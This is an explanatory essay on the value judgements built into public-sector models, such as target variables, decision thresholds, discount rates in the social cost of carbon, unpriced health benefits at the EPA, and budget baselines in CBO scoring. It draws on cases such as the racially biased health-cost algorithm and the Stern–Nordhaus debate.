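# Policy choices hidden in automated decision and forecasting models

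## What counts as a policy choice inside a model

Public bodies use models for much of their routine work. Budget offices use them to forecast deficits, environment agencies to estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, child-welfare offices to rank reports of neglect, and care services to calculate how much help an older person will receive. A model here means any set procedure that turns recorded information into an estimate, from a page of equations to a large neural network. The people who build a model have to make choices that data alone cannot determine, such as which outcome to predict and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. These choices can shift money and care from one group to another, but people who use the finished model often mistake them for technical details.

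A prediction is a model's estimate of something unknown, such as the chance that a patient will need hospital treatment next year. A decision rule ties the prediction to an action, such as having a nurse telephone every patient who scores above a certain level. Commercial software often delivers the estimate and the action together, so people can easily forget that somebody wrote the rule.

A choice made in building a model is a policy choice if it meets two conditions: a competent analyst with all the available data could choose differently without making a factual mistake, and choosing differently would change who gains, who loses or which goal comes first. The number of times a patient went to hospital last year may matter a great deal to that patient's score, but it is not a policy choice because it can be looked up in the records. Choosing between two computing libraries that return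 identical figures is not a policy choice either, because nobody is better or worse off for it. Choosing whether a health model should predict illness or spending meets both conditions, as a well-documented American case below shows.

New evidence can turn part of a policy choice into a matter of fact. A randomised trial might show which patients benefit most from extra nursing, for example, but no trial could settle how to weigh better health for one patient against money saved on another.

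A policy choice is implicit when the builders of a model include it without stating it as a choice to the people who use, authorise or are subject to the model. An error is a departure from what the designers intended, and a programmer can correct it, but code without errors can still contain an implicit choice. Implicit choices also differ from biased data, a phrase that covers at least two problems. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) separates statistical bias, where the sample or the measurements misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where accurate records reflect social arrangements that people may find objectionable. Better sampling can reduce statistical bias, but deciding what to do about an accurate record of an unjust situation is itself a policy choice.

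An implicit choice is also different from a secret one. A company can publish all its code and still leave the choice implicit, because the code shows which outcome the model predicts but not what the alternatives were. A confidential formula may apply a weighting that a legislature explicitly debated and voted on. An implicit choice can be a good one, even the one that most of the people affected would have made.

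### Where the choices enter

Designers face such choices at eight points at least, though few models involve all of them.

| Entry point | What somebody has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Which measurable outcome to predict, often as a stand-in for what users care about | Re-arrest as a stand-in for crime |
| Data | Whose records to learn from, and from which years | Only released defendants have a record of conduct on release |
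| Features | Which pieces of input data the model uses | Whether an old missed court date still counts |
| Grouping of scores | How to cut a continuous score into bands | Where "medium risk" ends and "high risk" begins |
| Threshold | At which score or probability a different action follows | The score that triggers a home visit |
| Baseline | Which assumed future to measure a proposal against | Whether a temporary tax cut expires on schedule |
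| Valuation | How much one outcome counts against another | The discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones |
| Override | Whether an official may replace the result, and on what grounds | A doctor enrols a patient with a low score |

Choosing a model's features can seem clerical but involve a value judgment. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial risk tool, used to advise judges on whether to release a defendant, whose designers chose to disregard failures to appear in court after a set period. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The old information might still help to predict behaviour, but those who removed it decided that it should not count against a person for ever.

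Sometimes no person picks the features. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts psychiatric models that use inputs a clinician helps select, such as cortical thickness, with deep neural networks that construct their own features from raw images during training. The network's designers still make a choice when they adopt the training procedure, but a clinician no longer has the chance to object to a particular input.

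Other choices come before any modelling. Someone decides which people the model covers and which actions it can recommend. If it covers people the police have arrested, for example, its population already depends on where the police patrol. A tool that sorts defendants into release, bail and detention cannot recommend a text-message reminder of the court date or help with transport, however accurate its predictions are.

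The standard for judging a finished model can be a policy choice too. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that among people who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among people labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race were later re-arrested. Both findings were correct. Mitchell and colleagues explain that when groups differ in their recorded re-arrest rates and prediction is imperfect, no tool can fully satisfy both standards of fairness. More data of the same kind would therefore not have settled which standard to use.

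### What a threshold implies

For thresholds, a short calculation brings out the value judgement. Suppose a service must decide whether to visit a person who may be in danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a visit that nobody needed) and C_FN the cost of a missed case. A visit turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying away has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Visiting is the cheaper course when

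p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and the two costs are equal at the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the two costs, C_FN / C_FP = (1 − p*) / p*. A service that acts at 20% risk therefore treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), while one that acts at 50% treats them as equally bad. If a missed case has a cost of 4 and a false alarm a cost of 1, the expected cost for a person at 30% risk is 1.2 without a visit and 0.7 with one, so the service visits. At 10% risk, the figures are 0.4 and 0.9, so it does not.

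If an agency acts at a stated probability, an analyst can reverse this calculation to find the weighting that would justify the threshold, even if nobody at the agency ever discussed one. But many agencies set the threshold according to how many staff they have, and the weighting then reflects a budget more than anyone's view of the harm.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people scored at 20% turn out to be in danger. If the true figure is 30%, an office that believes it is applying a ratio of four to one is actually applying 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to one. The formula further assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is seldom true of home visits. If a visit costs the same whether or not it is needed, and a missed case is weighted at four times that cost, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%.

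A further assumption is that each kind of mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing someone a loan for education is likely to affect their life very differently from refusing a similar-sized loan for a holiday home. A single threshold for everybody maximises total benefit only if the decision-maker ignores such differences and treats each decision as having no effect on other people.

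### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known example of the choice of target variable comes from American health care. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems rank patients with commercial software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

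The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had the insurance claims used to calculate the scores and the medical records that showed how ill the patients were. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th, their doctor received a summary of the case and considered whether to enrol them.

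The software did not use race as a feature. It predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so well: in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The difference arose because Black patients received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year, so an accurate forecast of spending had to understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely causes of this gap, including poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors, but do not say how much of the gap each explains.

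To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the most quoted figure, but the simulation relied on illness as doctors recorded it during the year, which is not available when patients are scored.

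A second experiment used models closer to what a developer could build. The team trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different target, and compared the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the remaining third.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
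|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In the table, a hospital that switches from total cost to chronic conditions finds fewer of its most expensive patients and more of its sickest, and nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group. The table can't show which of these results matters most. Obermeyer and colleagues call the original target reasonable, because the programme exists partly to reduce costs and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from it. The industry used cost as a target openly, but the choice still passed for a technical convention. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten leading tools of this kind, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

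Doctors could depart from the ranking, but their discretion changed the share of Black patients enrolled only slightly. That share was 19.2%, against 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. The researchers interpret the difference as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83, which is weak support for even a small correction. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

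After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They ran this test on existing records, with the stated goal of putting the improvements into a later version. The test shows that the remedy was available and easy to make, but not what happened to patients afterwards.

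Research on the wider question has grown since, from a small base. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) searched 11,500 citations for *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published that December. They found only 58 articles that met their criteria, even though such software is widely used.

### Inductive risk and the value-free ideal

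Modellers have traditionally held that experts supply the facts and somebody else supplies the values. Philosophers call the standard behind this view the value-free ideal. Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that the ideal excludes ethical and political values only from the step at which scientists decide what the evidence supports. Scientists may still let social concerns guide their choice of topic, and they may prefer one hypothesis to another for its accuracy or simplicity.

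The best-known argument against the ideal concerns that step. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. The threshold formula has the same structure, with C_FP and C_FN representing how bad the two mistakes are.

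Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, she argued that the consequences of error also bear on how researchers choose methods and characterise data. Some of the weighing of errors may therefore happen before anyone tests a hypothesis.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the opening premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses, arguing that their proper job is to assign probabilities. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is meant for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for monkeys might be too low for children. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis has to guess how the vaccine will be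 used and fix one standard of proof for all uses. Reporting the probability instead lets each user weigh the consequences of their own decision. The threshold formula fits this division of labour rather well, since the modeller supplies p and an accountable official sets p*.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which needs its own judgement about sufficient evidence. This does not seem to follow, since a person can hold a degree of belief without accepting a second hypothesis about it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. They have to put their results into a form that policy makers can use, and she holds that in practice this requires value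 judgements. For example, a developer who turns a risk score's probability into the label "high risk" has already made part of the official's decision.

Johnson considers a fallback position, in which the value-free ideal applies only to updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence. She doubts that anyone can cleanly separate values that serve truth from values that serve other ends. She argues that even if this separation were possible, the position would leave machine learning with very limited uses, because people want these programs to make or support decisions.

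For models in public use, Jeffrey's advice is sound about thresholds, and an agency that now receives only a label or a recommendation would often do better with a calibrated probability. The advice helps much less with the target variable, because a probability is always of a particular outcome. The hospital's software already gave a well-calibrated forecast, but patients still gained or lost places because it was forecasting spending. To extend Jeffrey's advice to targets, developers could report predictions for several of them side by side, as the three-model experiment did, and let the hospital choose among them. That would be an improvement, though somebody would still have to decide which targets to include.

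## The discount rate in estimates of climate damage

A tonne of carbon dioxide released this year will warm the planet for centuries. Adding up the harm from all those years into a single figure requires a discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts relative to a loss today. The developers of the hospital software did not have to make that choice, because it forecast spending only a year ahead. In estimates of climate damage, changing the rate by a few percentage points can make the result several times larger or smaller.

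### From a tonne to a sum of money

The social cost of carbon is the money value today of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes over time. To estimate it, economists run a climate-economy model twice. The model couples a simplified climate to a simplified world economy. The first run follows an assumed path of population, output and emissions over a century or more. The second run adds a small pulse of carbon dioxide in one year and is otherwise identical.

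In each run, the model converts emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and the concentration into a temperature. A damage function then converts the temperature into losses such as failed harvests, flooded property and early deaths, often as a share of world output. In one common version the share rises with the square of the warming, so three degrees do 2.25 times the harm of two, and an extra tonne does more harm in a world that is already hot. Subtracting the first run from the second leaves the extra damage in each future year. The analyst discounts each year's amount and adds them up:

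SCC = ΔD₀ + ΔD₁ / (1 + r) + ΔD₂ / (1 + r)² + …

Here ΔD₀, ΔD₁ and so on are the extra damage per tonne in each year, and r is the discount rate. Suppose a tonne does $1 of damage a year for 200 years. The present value of that damage is about $67 at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $18 at 5.5%.

Research can improve the middle steps, for example by showing more precisely how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide or how heat affects crops. The discount rate depends only partly on evidence.

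### Stern, Nordhaus and the Ramsey formula

Most of the argument about the rate uses a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. In the second term, ηg, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. This term therefore discounts future losses on the ground that they will fall on richer people.

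The best-known dispute over these terms followed the review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's preferred discount rate as 1.4%, much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first such models, used a rate of about 5.5% in the version he published soon after the review.

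| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $25 |
| Nordhaus | about 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | about 47 cents |

The last column comes from dividing $100 by 1.014¹⁰⁰, which is about 4, and by 1.055¹⁰⁰, which is about 211. Both rates are averages, because growth changes over time in both analyses. At these rates, the same flood a century from now counts more than fifty times as much in Stern's calculation as in Nordhaus's.

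Of the three values, only the growth rate g is a forecast that can eventually be checked against events. If Stern had assumed growth of 2% and kept his other two values, his discount rate would have been 2.1% and the $100 would have been worth about $12.50, half his figure. Lowering it further to 47 cents requires changing δ and η as well, though how much of the gap is due to each term depends on the order in which one changes them.

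Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the Review's call for urgent, sharp cuts in emissions depended "decisively" on a near-zero social discount rate and would not hold under more conventional assumptions. Nordhaus and Stern both accepted that emissions do harm and that the harm has a monetary cost, but they disagreed about how fast and how far to cut emissions.

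### Rates from markets and rates from ethics

Nordhaus based his discount rate on markets. He chose δ and η so that his model would roughly reproduce the returns people earn on capital, not as moral opinions. If ordinary investment earns 5.5% a year after inflation, a dollar invested today becomes about $211 in a century. Spending that dollar on a climate project that prevents $100 of damage a century from now would therefore leave our descendants with less than they could have had.

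The argument for using market rates is a serious one, and it does not require anyone to care less about the future. But it assumes that somebody makes the alternative investment and maintains it for a hundred years, and that the proceeds reach the people harmed by the climate. Market rates also reflect the choices of people alive now, since people born in 2100 cannot trade in today's markets. There are several market rates to choose from. Safe government bonds pay much less than shares because investors want compensation for risk. If climate damage is worst in futures where the economy is also doing badly, preventing it works like insurance, and the lower bond rate is the better guide.

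Stern saw no good ethical reason to value people's welfare less because they are born later, so he set δ above zero only to allow for the possibility that humanity will not survive. At his rate of 0.1% a year, wellbeing a century away keeps about 90% of its weight, which corresponds to a nearly 10% chance that humanity will have died out by then. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, it keeps about 23%. Nordhaus's δ can therefore look hard to defend, though he would reply that he set out to match the market return.

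Low discount rates also have odd consequences. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* quotes an example in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's method would justify spending 15% of the world's annual consumption now, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle, a result he called absurd.

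When η is 1, the damage grows with the economy as fast as ηg discounts it, so only the 0.1% from δ reduces the later losses. If growth and population stay constant, the losses for ever add up to roughly 8% of one year's output, the same order of magnitude as Nordhaus's figure. Raising η to 2 and leaving δ at 0.1% cuts the sum to about 0.05%. The example therefore counts against Stern's combination of values, and someone who shares his view of future generations can avoid the problem by giving less weight to losses among the rich.

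Caring strongly about inequality can weaken the case for urgent action. A person who does so will want a high η, which makes future people's losses count for less if they are richer than we are. This conclusion weakens if the damage falls mainly on people who are still poor, which an average growth rate doesn't show. It reverses if consumption shrinks. With consumption falling by 0.5% a year, η at 2 and δ at 0.1%, the discount rate is minus 0.9%, so a future loss counts for more than the same loss today.

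Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, objected on ethical grounds. They acknowledged that Stern had stressed that his parameters were ethical choices, but found his discussion of δ unbalanced because he did not consider agent-relative ethics, the view that people may give more weight to those close to them than to strangers. They traced this view back to David Hume and thought it likely to match public attitudes to later generations around the world. A government that respected those attitudes could choose a positive δ. The dispute is over whether widespread partiality towards one's own children and grandchildren makes it right to discount everybody else's.

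Some economists combine the two approaches. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, keep Ramsey's formula but choose δ and η to match evidence on interest rates and on the uncertainty of economic growth. Uncertainty lowers the effective rate over long periods. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth either $37 or 76 cents today, or about $19 on average. A constant rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint, would give the same value.

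### How far the experts agree

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked experts which long-term discount rate they would recommend and, separately, about its components. The more than 200 who replied recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. More than three-quarters found the median acceptable, and over 90% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. Most did not use the simple Ramsey formula to reach their recommendation, so agreement on the rate r does not show agreement on δ and η.

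A government that wants a defensible default could reasonably start from 2%. It could not claim that experts had settled the choice, because $100 of damage in a century is worth about $37 today at 1% and about $5 at 3%. Stern's 1.4% falls inside that range and Nordhaus's 5.5% is well above it. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey asked about a risk-free rate and he was matching the return on capital, which includes a reward for risk. Economists know more than most people about growth and interest rates, but their expertise does not obviously extend to how much people owe to future generations.

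These parameters were all public. Stern published his, and his team added a sensitivity analysis (a measurement of how the results change with the assumptions) soon after the main report. But the conclusion most people heard was that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, now and for ever. An economist could find the 0.1% behind that figure. A minister or newspaper reader who saw only the headline could not tell that a different view of future generations would have changed it.

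### The official American price of carbon

US federal agencies have used such estimates in their analyses since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). When an agency proposes a rule that would cut emissions, it can multiply the tonnes avoided by the official value per tonne and compare the result with the cost of compliance. A rule that avoids a million tonnes at a cost of $100 million costs more than its estimated climate benefit at $51 a tonne, but less at $190.

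The Obama administration formed an interagency working group, which produced a common set of values in 2010. Later administrations changed them several times.

| Year | Main value per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | The world's |
| 2013, as corrected by 2015 | $36 | 3% | The world's |
| From 2017 | $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | The United States' only |
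| 2021 | $51 | 3% | The world's |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | The world's |
| 2025 | None | None | None |

The values are not strictly comparable. The first is for a tonne emitted in 2010 and the second is for a tonne emitted in 2015, both in 2007 dollars. The others are for emissions in 2020, in prices closer to the time of publication. But the overall differences are much too large for inflation to explain.

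The working group published results for several discount rates from the start. For a tonne emitted in 2010, it estimated damage of about $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. The estimates rose in 2013 because the group used newer versions of the underlying models, with the same rates. In 2017, the first Trump administration disbanded the group, and agencies began to count only damage within the United States. That change reduced the value at 3% to about a seventh of the global figure, and using a 7% rate lowered it further, to about $1.

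The Biden administration restored the earlier method in 2021 and adjusted the values for inflation. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced them with new estimates based on more recent research. The main estimate of the cost of carbon rose from $51 to $190, but the discount rate also fell from 3% to 2%. At a rate of 2.5%, the older method gave $76 and the newer one $120, so new modelling seems to account for an increase of nearly 60%, and the lower rate for much of the rest. The comparison is approximate because the EPA also adopted a discounting rule of the kind that Newell and colleagues propose, in which the rate varies with growth. Real interest rates had been falling for decades, which was evidence for a lower discount rate. But someone who saw only the rise in the official cost could easily have thought that scientists had found nearly four times as much damage.

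Both domestic and global counts of climate damage also have defenders. An American agency spends American money under American law, and it usually counts effects on people in the United States. But carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere. If every country counted only its own losses, each would ignore most of the harm it does, and all would emit more than they would have agreed to together. A global value also gives negotiators something to ask other countries to match. Whether those countries would match it is an empirical question, but deciding how much foreigners' losses should count if they do not is a policy choice.

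On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump again disbanded the working group and withdrew its guidance. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) repeated his order's charge that the calculation had logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science and no foundation in legislation. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that agencies were to stop putting money values on climate damage unless their governing statutes "plainly required" it. The administration expected such cases to be "few to none", according to the memo as quoted by Argus Media. In those cases, agencies were to do the minimum and count only domestic effects, because the uncertainties were "too great". The opening summary of Chemnick's article gives the discarded value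 as "$190 per ton" without a discount rate, which is how the figure had usually been quoted.

In September 2026, the EPA repealed much of the 2024 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The agency relied largely on technical and economic findings, and the repeal takes effect on 16 November, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). The EPA kept some limits on new plants but proposed at the same time to remove those too. Zealan Hoover, who advised the agency under Biden, estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA scraps power plant emissions limits in sweeping rollback* (2026) that the rollback could add as much as 5.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

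Using his upper estimate, the added damage comes to about $1.1 trillion at the official value of $190 a tonne, $296 billion at the earlier value of $51, and between $6 billion and $41 billion at the 2017 values. An analysis that assigns no value to a tonne adds nothing to the total. These figures are crude because they treat every tonne as if it were emitted in 2020.

### Health benefits without a price

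In 2026 the EPA extended the argument from uncertainty to two ordinary air pollutants, ozone and PM2.5, which is fine particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. For decades the agency had estimated how many early deaths and illnesses a rule would prevent and had put a dollar value on them. These benefits were often the largest item in its analyses.

Analysts use the value of a statistical life to price a lower risk of death. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, explains the method with an example. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's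 life.

In January, in an economic analysis of limits on new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting money values on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling". It would still estimate the tons of pollution. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that, according to an internal email, the same language would apply to all proposals from the agency's air office, including the repeal of the power-plant limits.

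The EPA gave several reasons. It argued that single best estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and that the effects of pollution had become harder to measure as the air became cleaner. It questioned whether to count health gains in places that already meet the national air-quality standards. It also criticised its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, since a ton released near a large city does more harm than one released where few people live.

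The last point is a fair criticism of the shortcut and a reason to model each region separately or report a wider range, as Resources for the Future says the agency had often done. The agency's software produced probability ranges as well as single estimates, and its earlier analyses tested several assumptions about low concentrations. The institute's economists accept that uncertainty grows at those levels, but they cite expert reviews that found no threshold below which PM2.5 is harmless. They see the national standard as a policy tool and say that officials decide even the "adequate margin of safety" the law requires.

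Critics' strongest objection is that the EPA considered health benefits too uncertain to price but continued to price the costs to industry, which are uncertain too. In the turbine analysis, stricter limits for some turbines cost $19.4 million in present value at a 3% discount rate, and looser limits for others save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million. The net saving is between $33.8 million and $87 million at that rate, and between about $6 million and $27.5 million at 7%. The EPA had listed discount rates among the uncertainties that made health benefits too doubtful to price, but for costs it handled the same uncertainty by reporting results at two rates.

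The agency also used different time horizons. It counted 30 years of fuel savings for each of the more efficient turbines it expected operators to build by 2032, but it counted the operating costs and pollution cuts from the stricter limits only up to 2032. It disclosed both conventions, but a reader who sees only the net saving would not know that the agency counted fuel savings for decades longer than costs.

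The size of the missing health benefit depends on the baseline. The EPA's yearly figures for nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and PM2.5, add up to between 765 tons less pollution and 220 tons more by 2032 than under the existing 2006 limits, so the effect on health could be a small gain or a small loss. Compared with a stricter alternative, the difference could be much larger. The article *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that an analysis from 2024, when the agency first proposed new turbine limits, put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year.

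Critics say an unpriced benefit counts as zero. *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), a commentary in Mother Jones, accuses the agency of assigning "no value whatsoever" to cleaner air, and lists later decisions on vehicles, coal and oil plants, and wood products in which it did the same. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin had insisted in January that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, and its press secretary told GBH in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that health remained part of its deliberations.

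The critics are right about the arithmetic, since leaving a benefit out of a sum gives the same total as entering zero. An official can still read the agency's description of asthma and early death and give it weight, but outsiders can't tell how much. The official also has little to go on, because the EPA has stopped estimating how many deaths its rules prevent. Requiring more certainty before counting a benefit than before counting a cost is a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and so a case of inductive risk.

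The missing benefits can be very large. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the added harm from air pollution after the repeal of vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits. That estimate uses methods that the EPA now distrusts. An agency that doubts them could still calculate how large the health benefits would have to be to change its decision, and let readers judge whether benefits that large are likely.

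## The assumed policy in official forecasts

The choice of baseline affected how large the health effects of the EPA's turbine limits looked. It can matter even more in forecasts of public finances and epidemics, where forecasters have to assume what governments will do, often before they have decided. An economist projecting borrowing over the next decade must enter a tax rate for every year, and an epidemiologist projecting hospital admissions for January must assume that pubs will be either open or shut.

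The result is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if the assumed policy goes ahead. Headlines usually omit the condition. It can matter more than anything the forecaster knows about the economy or the disease, as Congress found in 2025.

### One tax bill and two baselines

In 2017, Congress cut income taxes for most American households and set many of the cuts to expire at the end of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made most of them permanent. It also cut spending on health insurance and food assistance and raised spending on immigration enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of legislation, had to compare the bill with a future in which it did not pass.

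An official forecast can use a current-law baseline, which assumes that every law takes effect as written, so a temporary tax cut ends on schedule. It can instead use a current-policy baseline, which assumes that the policies now in force continue, even if the law gives them an end date.

In June 2025, CBO estimated the cost of the Senate's version of the bill against two baselines. The bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits between 2025 and 2034 relative to current law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). At the request of Senate Republicans, CBO (2025) also estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion relative to a baseline that already included 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act.

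| Senate bill, 2025–2034 | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the 2017 tax cuts without the bill | They expire | 26 provisions continue |
| Change in revenue | −$4.5 trillion | −$0.8 trillion |
| Change in spending | −$1.2 trillion | −$1.3 trillion |
| Change in deficits | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Change in deficits from the tax title alone | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
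| Does the tax title raise deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The last two rows come from *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, a letter by CBO's director, Swagel (2025). They show that the disagreement is in the tax part of the bill, where the estimates differ by about $3.8 trillion, the same as the difference between the two totals.

The arithmetic is a subtraction:

effect of the bill = deficits with the bill − deficits in the baseline

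Continuing the 26 provisions would add about $3.8 trillion to the deficits projected under current law, and the current-policy baseline already includes that amount. The bill would add $3.3 trillion to the current-law deficits, so it counts as a $3.3 trillion increase against the current-law baseline but a $0.5 trillion reduction against the current-policy baseline. The government borrows the same amount either way. An early report in Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the $507.6 billion saving as a cost.

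The baseline also affected whether the bill could pass. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. That year's budget resolution allowed the tax title to add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade. A separate Senate rule lets members challenge provisions that would increase deficits in later years. On Swagel's figures, the tax title broke the $1.5 trillion limit and raised later deficits when measured against current law, but did neither when measured against current policy.

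The same budget resolution authorised the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. He did so. In the notes to its estimate, CBO named him and the resolution as the source of the adjustment, so readers of the notes could see who had made the choice.

### The case for each baseline

Supporters of a current-policy baseline can argue that a family whose tax bill rises in January because a tax cut has expired will regard that as a tax increase, and would not think Congress had handed out new money by preventing it. Current policy was probably also the better prediction, since few members of either party wanted all the 2017 cuts to lapse and many Democrats wanted to keep those for households below the top of the income scale. CBO's usual rules are not neutral either, because the 1985 budget act requires the agency to assume that large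 benefit programmes such as food stamps continue after their authorisation runs out, but has no such general rule for tax cuts.

The main argument for current law is that it counts each cost once. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut worth $100 billion a year for eight years and then makes it permanent. On a current-law baseline, the official cost is $800 billion for the first law and $1 trillion over the next decade for the extension. On a current-policy baseline used from the start, the first law would count as permanent, and the extension would rightly add nothing. But if Congress uses current law for the first vote and current policy for the second, it records $800 billion and then nothing, even though the tax cut is permanent. This is roughly what happened with the 2017 tax cuts, which were treated as temporary in their original cost estimate and as permanent in the Senate's 2025 baseline.

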